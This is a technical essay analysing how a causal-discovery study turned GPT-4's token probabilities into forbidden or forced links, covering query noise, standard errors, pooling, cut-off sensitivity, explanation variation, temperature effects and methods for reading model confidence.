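The last column is lopsided at low probabilities. A query on a link at 0.05 can easily return 0.09, but a disturbance of the same size in the other direction lowers it only to 0.03. The p(1−p) rule is meant for small disturbances, and 0.62 is large enough to make this asymmetry noticeable.

The close match between the two formulas is weaker evidence for constant logit noise than it looks. Any parabola that falls to zero at 0 and 1 is proportional to p(1−p). Most of the study's averages are near 0 or 1, where the probability varies little between queries, so the fitted curve is close to zero at both ends. Its shape in between comes from the decision to fit a parabola. A direct test would convert each query's probability to log-odds, compute the standard deviation for each link, and check whether it stays constant as p̄ changes. Fu and colleagues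 found roughly constant noise in the logits of open models, which makes the same pattern plausible in GPT-4.

### Much noisier than a single processor

Noise of 0.62 is far more than rounding produced on a single processor in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. There, noise of about 0.044 was enough to put a token with a probability near 0.5 among the most variable 1 per cent. The GPT-4 figure is 14 times as large, and it describes the average link. Even the lower reading of 0.28 is more than six times as large as 0.044. The variation is hard to call slight, because five queries on a link near 0.5 would typically span about 35 percentage points.

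The study set the temperature to 0.7, which may explain part of the gap. It assumes that GPT-4's reported probabilities already include the temperature. If they do, dividing the logits by 0.7 magnified their noise, and the noise in the raw logits was about 0.44, still ten times the single-processor figure.

The rest is harder to explain. Spreading a model over several processors can add variation, and a commercial service may send identical queries to machines with different hardware or software. The study's data cannot separate these causes, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. The curve is also an average over many links, so a few very unstable ones could have raised it.

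### What five queries can show about one link

The standard error is itself an estimate, and with five queries it is a poor one. It has the same relative error as the standard deviation it comes from, roughly 1/√(2(M − 1)), or 35 per cent for M = 5. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), gives exact figures for values that follow a bell curve:

| Number of measurements | Relative error of the estimated standard error |
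|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 10% |

Reducing the error in the estimate to 10 per cent takes about 50 queries, ten times as many as the study used. With five queries, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For a link with an estimated standard error of 0.013, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.037.

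This also affects the interval around p̄. When the standard deviation is known, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. When it is estimated from the same few measurements, the multiplier must be larger, because they may have fallen close together by chance. Statisticians take the multiplier from Student's t distribution. Morrison (2020), in *Replicate Error Worksheet*, gives 12.7 for two measurements and 4.30 for three. For five it is 2.78.

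Suppose five queries average 0.05 with a standard error of 0.013. The 1.96 multiplier gives an interval from 0.025 to 0.075, and the correct multiplier gives one from 0.014 to 0.086. With five queries, intervals calculated with 1.96 contain the long-run average about 88 per cent of the time instead of 95.

### What pooling gains

Pooling uses information from other links to estimate the standard error for each one. Suppose the five queries on one link average 0.04 and fall within a few thousandths of each other. The standard error calculated from those five alone might be 0.001, which would put the link safely below the cut-off of 0.05. The fitted curve gives 0.0105 at that probability, about ten times as much. If the link is as noisy as the others, the curve's estimate is much closer to the true standard error, and the five queries agreed so closely by chance.

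This is established practice in measurement. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, recommends computing a standard deviation for each set of duplicate measurements and then pooling them whenever possible. JCGM notes that an uncertainty based on other knowledge can be more reliable than one based on a few repeated measurements.

Pooling the sets could make the noise estimate much more precise. Each set of five queries provides four independent pieces of information about the spread, so 1,650 sets provide 6,600. If every link had the same logit noise and the sets were independent, the pooled estimate would have a relative error below 1 per cent, and the interval multiplier would return to 1.96.

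The pooling method also biases the noise estimate, because Takayama and colleagues fitted their curve to the standard errors themselves. According to the formula in JCGM, a standard deviation estimated from five values is on average about 6 per cent too low. A curve fitted to such estimates is too low by the same amount, however many links are pooled. Averaging the squared standard deviations and taking the square root at the end removes nearly all of this bias. Correcting for it would raise the noise estimate slightly, from 0.62 to about 0.66.

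### What pooling assumes

The first assumption is that one curve applies to every causal link. Takayama and colleagues explicitly take the relation to be "almost independent of the domains". But 990 of the 1,650 points, or 60 per cent, come from the protein data, so the curve mostly describes questions about proteins. A user who applies it to car engines or blood pressure is assuming that GPT-4's answers are equally noisy on those subjects.

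This could have been tested in the published analysis. If all links had the same logit noise, their individual standard errors would scatter around the curve by about 36 per cent, because each comes from only five queries. Wider scatter would mean that some links are noisier than others, and the curve would give those noisier links a standard error that is too small.

The 1,650 points are also not fully independent, because they come from only 202 links, each appearing five or nine times under different prompts. If GPT-4 is unusually unstable on one link, all of that link's points may be affected.

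Only about 80 of the 460 averages the paper prints for the car, weather and health data lie between the two cut-offs, so few of the points do much to determine the height of the curve. Those few also scatter the most, but an ordinary least-squares fit treats every point as equally reliable. The paper's stated uncertainty of 0.0030, or about 1 per cent, for the coefficient 0.2783 is therefore probably too small.

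The remaining assumption is that the five queries within each set are independent. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical laboratories, warns that dividing by the square root of the number of measurements is sometimes wrong. JCGM tells users to ask first how independent their repeated measurements are. Five identical prompts sent within a few seconds may not be independent, because the same disturbance could affect them all.

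A shared disturbance makes the average of the five values less accurate than √5 implies. It also makes the values more alike than they would be if they came from different occasions. With a correlation of 0.3 between queries, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.8. Pooling cannot correct this, because every set would have the same defect. Spreading the queries over hours or days would help, as long as the provider does not change the model meanwhile.

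JCGM gives the example of estimating a property of a material by measuring one specimen five times. These measurements don't show how specimens differ, so that variation has to be measured separately and added. The causal-link study closely matches this example, because GPT-4's written explanation, like the specimen, stays the same through all five queries.

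## From standard error to decision: when a causal link is forbidden or forced

For every possible link, Takayama and colleagues calculate an average probability of "yes" and an estimated standard error. The search algorithm can't use these numbers directly because it accepts only instructions about which links to forbid or force. They therefore forbid a link if its average is below 0.05, force it if the average is above 0.95, and otherwise leave it for the search to decide.

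### What a constraint means to each algorithm

The same average can lead to different instructions for the three algorithms:

| Average probability of "yes" | PC | DirectLiNGAM | Exact Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No direct arrow | No path, direct or indirect | No direct arrow |
| From 0.05 up to 0.95 | Open | Open | Open |
| 0.95 or more | Direct arrow required | Path required | Open |

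Exact Search cannot take forced links, so only the lower cut-off affects it. In DirectLiNGAM, the constraints apply to paths, which can run through other variables. Forbidding a path from age to blood sugar therefore also rules out the route through body mass index, so a mistaken ban can remove more from the graph in DirectLiNGAM than in PC.

The question GPT-4 answered covers both direct and indirect effects, which suits DirectLiNGAM better than PC. In the car data, GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.996 that engine displacement (the total volume of the cylinders) affects acceleration. In the reference graph, displacement affects acceleration only through horsepower. Takayama and colleagues suggest that this indirect effect may partly explain the high probability. With PC, however, the rule forces a direct arrow from displacement to acceleration when the probability is 0.996.

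DirectLiNGAM also needs constraints without loops. If they contain one, such as A to B to C and back to A, the program deletes as few links as it can to break it. If there are several ways to do this, the program runs the search with each version and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances how well a model fits the data against its complexity. So one average that crosses a cut-off can change how the program treats a different link.

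### How much the choice of cut-offs matters

Takayama and colleagues describe the two cut-offs as heuristics that follow the conventions of statistical significance. In a significance test, 0.05 is the rate at which the test would reject a true null hypothesis by chance. A GPT-4 probability of 0.05 has no such error rate, so the resemblance doesn't justify the cut-offs.

The paper's better argument is that the exact cut-offs hardly matter. Where the knowledge is clear, GPT-4's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so any sensible pair of cut-offs would give the same constraints. Readers can check this against the 460 averages the paper prints for the car, weather and health data.

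The argument works well for the prompt without statistical results, where only 5 of the 92 averages lie between the cut-offs. For the four prompts that included results from the first search, 76 of the 368 averages lie between them, about four times the share. Those results sometimes contradicted the answers GPT-4 gave without them. For the link from age to HbA1c, the blood-sugar measure, the average was 0.986 without the statistical results and between 0.046 and 0.723 with them.

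Moving the cut-offs to 0.10 and 0.90 would change 18 of the 460 constraints, or 4 per cent. Moving them to 0.01 and 0.99 would change about 60, or 13 per cent. Most of those 60 would become open links, so more links would be determined from the data.

### The chance that the true average is below 0.05

An appendix to the paper tests how far random variation could affect the decision to forbid a link. In this test, the "true" value is the average of the values GPT-4 would give over a very large number of queries with the same prompt and explanation. This average has nothing to do with whether the causal link exists.

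The first test assumes that the true value follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred on the measured average p̄. The standard deviation of this distribution is the standard error from the fitted curve. The chance that the true value is below the cut-off is then

P(true < 0.05) = Φ((0.05 − p̄) / SE(p̄))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. (The paper's integral starts at zero instead of minus infinity, which changes the results below by less than 0.0001.)

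Takayama and colleagues conclude that the true value is "almost certainly" below 0.05 when the measured average is 0.04 or less, and "almost certainly" above it when the average is 0.08 or more. They also say that the chance stays between 0.999 and 0.001 for averages from 0.032 to 0.108. The printed equations give a wider zone of doubt. The chances in this table come from a fresh calculation with those equations and do not appear in the paper:

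| Measured average | Standard error from the curve | Chance that the true value is below 0.05 | What the paper's text implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.0084 | 0.98 | Just under 0.999 |
| 0.040 | 0.0105 | 0.83 | Almost certainly below |
| 0.050 | 0.0130 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.080 | 0.0203 | 0.07 | Almost certainly above |
| 0.108 | 0.0266 | 0.015 | Just over 0.001 |

When the average is 0.04, the true value has about a one in six chance of being on the other side of the cut-off. For the printed equations to give 0.999 and 0.001, the averages would have to be about 0.028 and 0.172.

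Dividing every standard error by √2 reproduces the stated range exactly. On a grid with steps of 0.001, the averages with a chance between 0.999 and 0.001 then run from 0.032 to 0.108. A program could produce this result if it calculated Φ from the error function and left out a factor of √2. This is only an inference from the numbers, and checking the study's public code could settle it. Even with the smaller standard errors, the chance at 0.04 is 0.91, which is still not almost certain.

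The normal distribution is an approximation. If the variation is instead normal in log-odds, with the same noise at every probability, the chance is 0.80 at an average of 0.04 and 0.04 at an average of 0.08. Misestimating the standard error has a larger effect. If a shared disturbance across the five queries makes the true standard error 1.8 times as large, as a correlation of 0.3 would, the chances become about 0.7 and 0.2.

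The test also does not give the chance that repeating the experiment would reverse the decision. A new average of five queries has its own random error, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation √2 times the standard error of one average. For a link measured at 0.04, a new set of five queries has about a 25 per cent chance of averaging 0.05 or more, compared with a 17 per cent chance that the true value is that high.

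Takayama and colleagues point out that a lower cut-off would narrow the range of doubtful averages but leave more links open. With a cut-off of 0.05, averages from about 0.035 to 0.085 have at least a 5 per cent chance of being on the wrong side. With a cut-off of 0.01, that range is only about 0.007 to 0.018. But because GPT-4's averages cluster near zero, each range contains about 13 of the 460 printed averages, so lowering the cut-off would leave roughly as many doubtful decisions.

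### Links that fell close to a cut-off

When the prompt included the strength of each arrow from the first search, GPT-4's average probability that fuel economy affects horsepower was 0.051, just above the cut-off of 0.05. The curve gives a standard error of 0.0133 at that point, so the average is 0.001/0.0133, or 0.075, standard errors above the cut-off. The chance that the true value is below 0.05, which would lead to a different decision, is therefore 0.47.

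The rule leaves this link open, but the chance that the long-run average would forbid it is close to 50 per cent. If the true value is 0.051, it would take more than 3,000 queries to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is above 0.05.

The car data contain several other averages near a cut-off:

| Link | Statistical results in the prompt | Average | Decision | Chance that the true value would change it |
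|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy → horsepower | Arrow strengths | 0.051 | Open | 0.47 |
| Fuel economy → horsepower | List of arrows | 0.056 | Open | 0.34 |
| Acceleration → fuel economy | List of arrows | 0.058 | Open | 0.30 |
| Displacement → weight | Arrow strengths | 0.954 | Forced | 0.37 |
| Acceleration → fuel economy | Strengths and resampling frequencies | 0.940 | Open | 0.26 |
| Displacement → acceleration | Strengths and resampling frequencies | 0.964 | Forced | 0.07 |

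None of these links is in the reference graph, which does have a link from weight to displacement, on the reasoning that heavier cars need larger engines. At 0.954, the rule forces the search to include a path from displacement to weight, which is the wrong direction. There is a 37 per cent chance that the rule would have neither forced nor forbidden this path if it had used the true value.

The prompt with arrow strengths produced two of the values closest to a decision threshold, 0.051 and 0.954. If the errors on the two links are independent, the chance that both true values would lead to the published decisions is 0.53 × 0.63, or about one in three.

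An error near the lower cut-off can also remove a link that experts accept. In the health data, the average for the link from age to HbA1c was 0.046 with the same type of prompt. This is below the cut-off of 0.05, so the rule forbids the link, although Takayama and colleagues treat it as established by medical research. There is a 37 per cent chance that the true value is at least 0.05, in which case the rule should have left the link open.

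Only 14 of the 460 printed averages lie within 0.01 of a cut-off, and none of the 14 came from the prompt without statistical results. But averages for the same link differed between prompts by much more than the standard error. For the link from fuel economy to horsepower, the averages from the five prompts were 0.000, 0.056, 0.000, 0.051 and 0.314.

### What an AUC of 0.899 measures

The second test in the appendix is a simulation that covers the 77 averages from 0.032 to 0.108 in steps of 0.001. For each average, it draws 1,000 possible true values from the normal distribution used in the first test. Of the 77,000 draws, those below 0.05 count as cases the rule should forbid, and the rest count as cases it should not.

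The resulting area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.899. The curve plots the share of cases correctly forbidden against the share wrongly forbidden as the cut-off on the measured average moves. The AUC is the chance that a random case with a true value below 0.05 has a lower measured average than a random case with a true value of 0.05 or more, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

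Takayama and colleagues describe 0.899 as excellent discrimination, using a scale from a statistics textbook, and infer that the decision process is statistically valid for common-sense questions. The number is correct, since the printed equations give 0.899 with the full standard error. If a factor of √2 was missing from the first test, the mistake affected the simulation only through the choice of range.

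That choice has a large effect on the result. The same calculation gives these values for other ranges:

| Range of measured averages | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.040 to 0.060 | About 0.70 |
| 0.032 to 0.108 | 0.899 |
| 0 to 0.200 | About 0.98 |

The noise is the same in all three rows, but a wider range adds easy cases, in which the measured average is so far from the cut-off that random variation almost never matters. The simulation also gives every average equal weight, although real averages are much more common near zero. An AUC weighted by how often each average occurs would probably be higher, because most real cases are easy. With or without that weighting, we can learn little from a single AUC about the links that are in doubt.

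The AUC also combines the results for all possible cut-offs, while the study uses only one. At a cut-off of 0.05, the rule forbids about 65 per cent of the simulated cases it should forbid and leaves open 93 per cent of the others. About one in five of the simulated bans is a mistake. These figures apply only to the chosen range, but they describe the rule more directly than the AUC does.

The only information from GPT-4 in the simulation is the pair of coefficients in the fitted error curve. The simulation starts with a measured average and draws true values around it, so its result follows from the curve, the cut-off and the range. It uses no new answers from GPT-4, which could have contradicted the curve, for example if a second set of five queries had disagreed with the first more often than predicted. The study reports this test only for forbidden links, not for forced ones, although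 the curve is symmetrical and an average of 0.96 is therefore as uncertain relative to 0.95 as 0.04 is relative to 0.05.

The AUC compares GPT-4's measured probability with its simulated long-run probability. A model that gave every link a probability of 0.000 would pass this test perfectly, even if half the links were real.

Some of the study's constraints were stable but contradicted its own reference graphs. Without statistical results in the prompt, GPT-4's answers led the rule to forbid 1 of the 5 reference links for cars, 2 of the 6 for weather and 9 of the 19 for proteins. The forbidden car link runs from weight to displacement, and the forbidden weather links run from longitude to temperature and to precipitation. The averages for these three links all round to 0.000, so random variation did not cause those errors.

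The reference graphs can be disputed too. The published analysis behind the car graph linked weight and displacement without settling which causes the other, and Takayama and colleagues chose the direction themselves. They also mention that a common cause outside the dataset might explain the relationship. Repeating the query could not resolve such a disagreement, because GPT-4 gives nearly the same answer every time.

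### From the constraints to the causal graph

Both tests examine only the constraints, but the purpose of the method is to produce a better causal graph, and changing a constraint may not change the graph. Allowing a previously forbidden link has no effect if the search would not draw it from the data, and forcing a link has no effect if the search would have drawn it anyway.

The study's main results include both outcomes. On the weather data, three versions of the prompt gave PC constraints that differed from the reference graph in 8, 9 and 8 places, but all three final graphs had the same scores, with 5 differences each. On the protein data, the same three versions gave constraints with 19, 43 and 23 differences, and the final graphs had 15, 25 and 23. Takayama and colleagues suggest that with few variables, a search may reach the same best graph from different constraints.

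A comparison of language models in the same paper supports the same conclusion. One model wrote the explanations for the weather links, and another, or sometimes the same one, gave the yes/no probabilities. When GPT-4-1106-preview wrote the explanations, the final graphs had identical scores whichever of the five models Takayama and colleagues used for the probabilities. When GPT-4o wrote them, the final graphs had between 4 and 7 differences from the reference, depending on which model gave the probabilities. Changing the model is a much larger disturbance than repeating a query, so the identical scores suggest that some graphs would easily survive random variation. The GPT-4o results suggest that we cannot assume this of every graph.

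For the car prompt with arrow strengths, the two doubtful averages, 0.051 and 0.954, allow four combinations of constraints, because the first link can be open or forbidden and the second can be open or forced. The study ran the search with one of these combinations. Running it with the other three would be a simple, direct check of whether either choice affects any arrow in the final graph.

The resampling counts from the first search provide a similar check on the data by measuring how much the graph depends on which cars, weather stations or workers happened to be in the sample. The study did not repeat the second search with constraints drawn from the uncertainty in GPT-4's answers, so it has no matching count for that source of variation.

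The cut-offs cause some of the difficulty, because they turn 0.049 and 0.051 into different instructions. Later work has tried to use uncertain answers more flexibly. Verma (2026), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, combines a language model's answers with the observed data and chooses which links to ask about by how informative the answers are likely to be. Across several datasets and language models, this method recovered causal graphs more accurately than earlier methods and was robust to noise in the models' answers.

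## What the causal-link study held fixed: the explanation, the answer format and the temperature

The standard error in the causal-link study measures variation when GPT-4 receives exactly the same final question again. Takayama and colleagues list three limits on their sensitivity analysis: all five queries reuse one explanation, GPT-4 sometimes gives a noticeable probability to words other than "yes" and "no", and every run used a temperature of 0.7. Any of these can affect whether the rule forbids a link, forces it or leaves it open, and repeating the same query more often would not reveal that effect.

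### One explanation out of many

At a temperature of 0.7 the software picks the words of GPT-4's explanation partly at random, so a second request would normally produce a different text. As with any text that a model writes before its answer, the overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the explanations a that GPT-4 might write:

P(yes) = Σₐ P(a) × P(yes | a)

The study samples one explanation, a, and measures P(yes | a) five times. With more queries, the average would converge to P(yes | a) for that explanation, which can be far from P(yes), the probability averaged over the explanations the model could give.

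Suppose four out of five possible explanations cover only a direct effect and lead to a probability of 0.01, while the fifth mentions an indirect route and leads to 0.30. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.068, which is above the cut-off of 0.05 and would leave the link open. But a study that samples only one explanation has an 80 per cent chance of measuring 0.01 and forbidding the link. The fitted curve gives a standard error of 0.0026 at 0.01, so the result would be about 15 standard errors below the cut-off and the ban would look certain.

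These numbers are invented, but the study's prompts make such a split plausible. The explanation prompt is about a direct effect, while the final question is about a direct or indirect one. The answer may therefore depend on whether the explanation happens to include an indirect route.

The effect of variation in the explanations can be measured by asking for several new explanations, repeating the final question with each, and comparing the resulting probabilities. Takayama and colleagues write that it is practically impossible to evaluate the variation in the explanations quantitatively. The difference between two texts is hard to quantify, but the decision depends only on the probabilities that the texts lead to.

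The study did not do this, but it did use five versions of the prompt, which gives some idea of how far the earlier text can move the answer. These are the averages for four links when the search algorithm was DirectLiNGAM:

| Link | No statistical results | List of arrows | Resampling frequencies | Arrow strengths | Strengths and frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower → fuel economy | 0.997 | 0.128 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
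| Horsepower → acceleration | 0.998 | 0.828 | 0.996 | 0.435 | 0.989 |
| Altitude → sunshine | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.874 | 0.039 | 0.534 |
| Temperature → precipitation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.987 |

Four of the five prompts force the link from horsepower to fuel economy, and the fifth leaves it open. For the link from altitude to sunshine, one prompt forces it, two forbid it and two leave it open. Across the car and weather data, the prompts gave differing instructions for 20 of the 50 possible links, including 5 that one prompt forced and another forbade. Results were stable for questions with an obvious answer. For example, every average for a link into altitude, latitude or longitude rounds to 0.000.

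Because the five prompts differ in content, the spread between them does not estimate how much randomly redrawing the same explanation would change the answer. The final question also repeats the whole first prompt, so the statistical results can affect the answer directly as well as through the explanation.

The closest the study came to a redraw was comparing two prompts that differed only in whether they gave numerical strengths for the arrows found in DirectLiNGAM's first search. That search had found no arrow from horsepower to fuel economy or to acceleration, so both prompts reported no direct effect for either link. With the strengths added, the average for fuel economy rose from 0.128 to 0.969, and the average for acceleration fell from 0.828 to 0.435.

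In log-odds, the rise for fuel economy is 5.4, almost nine times the estimated standard deviation of a single query (0.62), so noise in the repeated queries can't explain it. It is hard to see why the added numbers would push the two links in opposite directions. Some of the movement may come from the particular explanation GPT-4 wrote, but the study has only one explanation per prompt and link, so it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the added numbers.

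### Models that reason before they answer

The same limit applies to any model that reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning serves as the explanation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models reason about the same question several times and state their confidence in words each time. The stated confidence varied even between lines of reasoning that led to the same answer. Training that rewarded calibrated confidence reduced this variation and made models less likely to state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

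Damani and colleagues also tested token probabilities, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with a reward for correct answers only. The model reasoned before answering questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they took the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence. It answered 63 per cent correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 0.36. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence must have been about 0.99. The researchers explain that the model usually reaches an answer while it reasons, which inflates the probability of the answer that follows.

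With such a model, a cut-off of 0.95 would accept most of the wrong answers too. The probabilities were useless as estimates of accuracy, but the small differences near 1 still helped to rank the answers. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 72 per cent of pairs, the best result of the seven methods in that comparison.

Welch and colleagues measured how quickly earlier text can produce this near-certainty. They had a model reason about and answer each of 200 mathematics questions about images several times in a row, with all the earlier text still in view. The log probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round. In the second, it rose almost to zero, which corresponds to a probability close to 1. Part of this rise comes from the model repeating an answer already in the text. But Welch and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning has the same effect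 to a lesser degree, even if it never states the answer word for word. On another set of image questions, the model's confidence tended to be higher when its reasoning mentioned the answer more often, including when the answer was wrong.

Similarly, the final prompt in the causal-link study includes GPT-4's explanation. An average of 0.999 may mean that the explanation had a clear conclusion, but it is weak evidence that another explanation would have the same one.

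Users of some current models can no longer hold the reasoning fixed. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that cannot run with reasoning switched off. A user could still paste a fixed explanation into the prompt, but the model would add new reasoning before each answer. These users may not get token probabilities either. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

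### When "yes" and "no" don't add up to one

The final prompt allows only "yes" or "no", but GPT-4 can still give some probability to other tokens. The average probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to between 0.99 and 1 for about 1,400 of the 1,650 points in the study's analysis, and to between 0.95 and 0.99 for about 170. For the remaining 80 or so, about 5 per cent, the sum is below 0.95, which Takayama and colleagues call a clear violation of faithfulness.

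The rule uses the probability of "yes" alone. It could instead use a rescaled value, the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.045 and "no" has 0.80, the rescaled value is 0.045/0.845, or about 0.053. With that value, the rule would leave open a link that it forbids under the raw probability.

Rescaling can only raise the probability of "yes". It can therefore lift a ban or force an open link, but it can never do the reverse. It also has a much larger effect at the upper cut-off:

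| Sum of "yes" and "no" | Raw "yes" values for which rescaling lifts a ban | Raw "yes" values for which rescaling forces an open link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0495 to 0.05 | 0.9405 to 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 to 0.05 | 0.9025 to 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.0425 to 0.05 | 0.8075 to 0.85 |

If the sum is below 0.95, the raw rule cannot force a link. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.93 and "no" has a probability of 0.01, the raw rule leaves the link open even though "yes" is 93 times as likely.

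Under the prompt with strengths and resampling frequencies, the link from acceleration to fuel economy had a borderline average of 0.940. Rescaling would force this link if "yes" and "no" add up to about 0.989 or less. The fitted line for the whole dataset gives a typical sum of about 0.988 at this average, which is just low enough. The link from age to blood sugar had a borderline average of 0.046, and rescaling would lift the ban on it only if the sum were 0.92 or less. The paper prints the averages for "yes" but not for "no", so readers can't check either case.

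Whether rescaling is justified depends on what the other tokens are. Write p for the probability of "yes", q for the probability left over after "yes" and "no", and h for the share of that leftover that would amount to a "yes" if the model finished its answer. The probability of an answer that means "yes" is then

p + q × h

Rescaling splits the leftover between "yes" and "no" in the same proportions as the rest, so h, the share of the leftover that means "yes", equals p divided by the sum for "yes" and "no". In the example with 0.045 for "yes" and 0.80 for "no", the leftover is 0.155 and rescaling sets h to 0.053. The total for "yes" reaches the cut-off of 0.05 once h exceeds 0.032, so if just over 3 per cent of the leftover means "yes", the ban is a mistake by the study's own rule.

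Some of the leftover probability may belong to the same answer in another form, such as "Yes" with a capital letter or a token that begins with a space. OpenAI's guide has an example in which the two most likely tokens both read "Technology". It is better to add the probabilities of such variants to the answer they express than to rescale. If the leftover probability is on the beginning of a sentence, such as "The" or "It", the verdict would come later and one token can't show what it would be, so rescaling is a guess.

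Rescaling is hardest to defend when the leftover probability is on words such as "possibly" or "unclear". Takayama and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases GPT-4 may be unable to choose either answer from the explanation it has. If that is right, the leftover probability is a sign of doubt, and rescaling makes the answer look more certain than it is. In the earlier example, rescaling would raise the average from 0.93 to 0.99, and the search would have to include the link.

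Looking at the tokens would often resolve the question. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, programmers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service may return fewer. Takayama and colleagues propose either preventing the violations or extending the method to allow for them.

### Which temperature the probabilities refer to

Temperature divides the logits, so with only two possible tokens it also divides the log-odds. A probability of 0.05 at temperature 1 has log-odds of −2.94. Dividing by 0.7 gives −4.21, which is a probability of 0.015. The same calculation for other values shows that the choice of temperature can change a decision without any change in the model:

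| Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.7 | Instruction at temperature 1 | Instruction at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | Open | Forbidden |
| 0.10 | 0.042 | Open | Forbidden |
| 0.113 | 0.050 | Open | At the cut-off |
| 0.20 | 0.121 | Open | Open |

A cut-off of 0.05 therefore has no fixed meaning without a stated temperature. This is hard to deal with because it is unclear which temperature the returned numbers refer to. Takayama and colleagues assume that OpenAI's log probabilities already reflect the temperature setting, on the grounds that earlier GPT models used the standard softmax formula and that the service lets users set a temperature. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked the log probabilities of commercial models, define them as the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature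 the software uses to pick tokens.

It is unclear from OpenAI's reference page whether the temperature setting affects the log probabilities the service returns, but the company's older guide strongly suggests that it doesn't. In an example that classifies headlines, the code sets the temperature to zero, yet the service returned 97.23 per cent for "Art" and 1.39 per cent for "Sports". If the temperature had been applied to these probabilities, "Art" would have had 100 per cent and "Sports" zero.

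This is not quite proof for the causal-link study. The example used a different model, GPT-4o mini. Software also has to treat a temperature of zero as a special case, because it cannot divide by zero. The software might return unadjusted numbers only at that temperature.

The spacing of the log probabilities offers another way to check. In all the guide's printed examples, the gaps between competing tokens' log probabilities are multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny rounding differences. An open model's rounded logits had the same step. Dividing the logits by 0.7 would increase the step to about 0.179. Anyone with the causal-link study's original log probabilities could look for either spacing, provided that GPT-4 rounded its logits similarly.

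Users of open models can choose whether the log probabilities they get reflect the temperature. By default, vLLM returns log probabilities from before it applies the temperature, and its "processed_logprobs" setting returns them after the temperature and other adjustments.

The question does not affect the constraints that the study actually used, because its rule works on whatever numbers the service returned. But it does affect anyone who copies the cut-offs to another service. If the study's numbers do include the temperature, converting them to temperature 1 would change the instruction for 21 of the 250 printed averages in the car and weather data. Ten bans would become open links, and 11 forced links would become open. If the numbers are already at temperature 1, converting them to 0.7 would change 7 of the 250. (Both counts treat "yes" and "no" as the only tokens.)

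The estimate of GPT-4's noise also assumes that the returned log probabilities include the temperature. If they don't, the standard deviation of 0.62 in the log-odds already describes the raw logits, and the gap between GPT-4 and the open models on a single processor is wider.

A user can test this directly by sending one question with a middling probability several times at a temperature of 0.7 and several times at 1.4, then comparing the average log-odds. The log-odds at 1.4 will be half those at 0.7 if the service applies the temperature, and about the same if it doesn't. It is probably too late to try this on the model in the study, because OpenAI had announced that GPT-4-1106-preview would shut down on 23 October 2026.

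Temperature also affects how much probability goes to tokens other than "yes" and "no". Suppose that at temperature 1 "yes" has a probability of 0.045, "no" has 0.80 and one other token has the remaining 0.155. At temperature 0.7, the other token's probability falls to 0.086. If the 0.155 is instead split equally among 31 tokens, their total falls to 0.021. The study's count of 80 clear violations may therefore depend as much on its temperature setting as on GPT-4, and a run at temperature 1 could have produced more.

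Lowering the temperature also makes the explanations more alike, but it does not make relying on one explanation any safer. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 would write nearly the same explanation every time, so the five queries would again measure P(yes | a) for that one text. Repeating the run would not reveal whether most of the other explanations GPT-4 could have written lead to a different answer.

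## Reading probabilities or counting repeated answers: research scores, medical questions and abstention

The causal-link study took GPT-4's confidence directly from the probability of one token. The main alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Counting works with any model, including those that no longer return token probabilities, but it usually takes far more queries to reach the same precision.

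### Scoring 96,800 research articles

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested the two approaches on articles from the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Its assessors grade each piece of work from 1* (nationally relevant) to 4* (world leading). Thelwall and Yang gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 96,800 articles and compared three ways of getting a score.

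In the standard method, the model is asked for a score and can use up to 1,000 tokens, so it often discusses the article first. The final score is the average over repeated queries. In the percentage method, the model is asked to list the chance of each grade. In the token-probability method, the model is asked for only a grade, and the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 are read at the position where the grade appears. Thelwall and Yang took the standard method's results from an earlier study and ran each of the other two prompts five times per article.

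Both new methods turn four numbers into a weighted average. If pₖ is the weight of grade k, and the weights add up to one, the score is

S = 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + 3×p₃ + 4×p₄

In one of the paper's examples, the token probabilities were 0.9968 for 3, 0.0032 for 2 and 0.00005 for 4, which gives a score of 2.997.

The organisers destroyed the assessors' grades for individual articles as a matter of policy, so Thelwall and Yang instead used the average grade of the department that submitted each article and measured how well the model's ranking agreed with it. The paper plots these correlations without printing their values, so only their order is clear. Across all fields combined, token probabilities did best, the standard method came next, and stated percentages did much worse.

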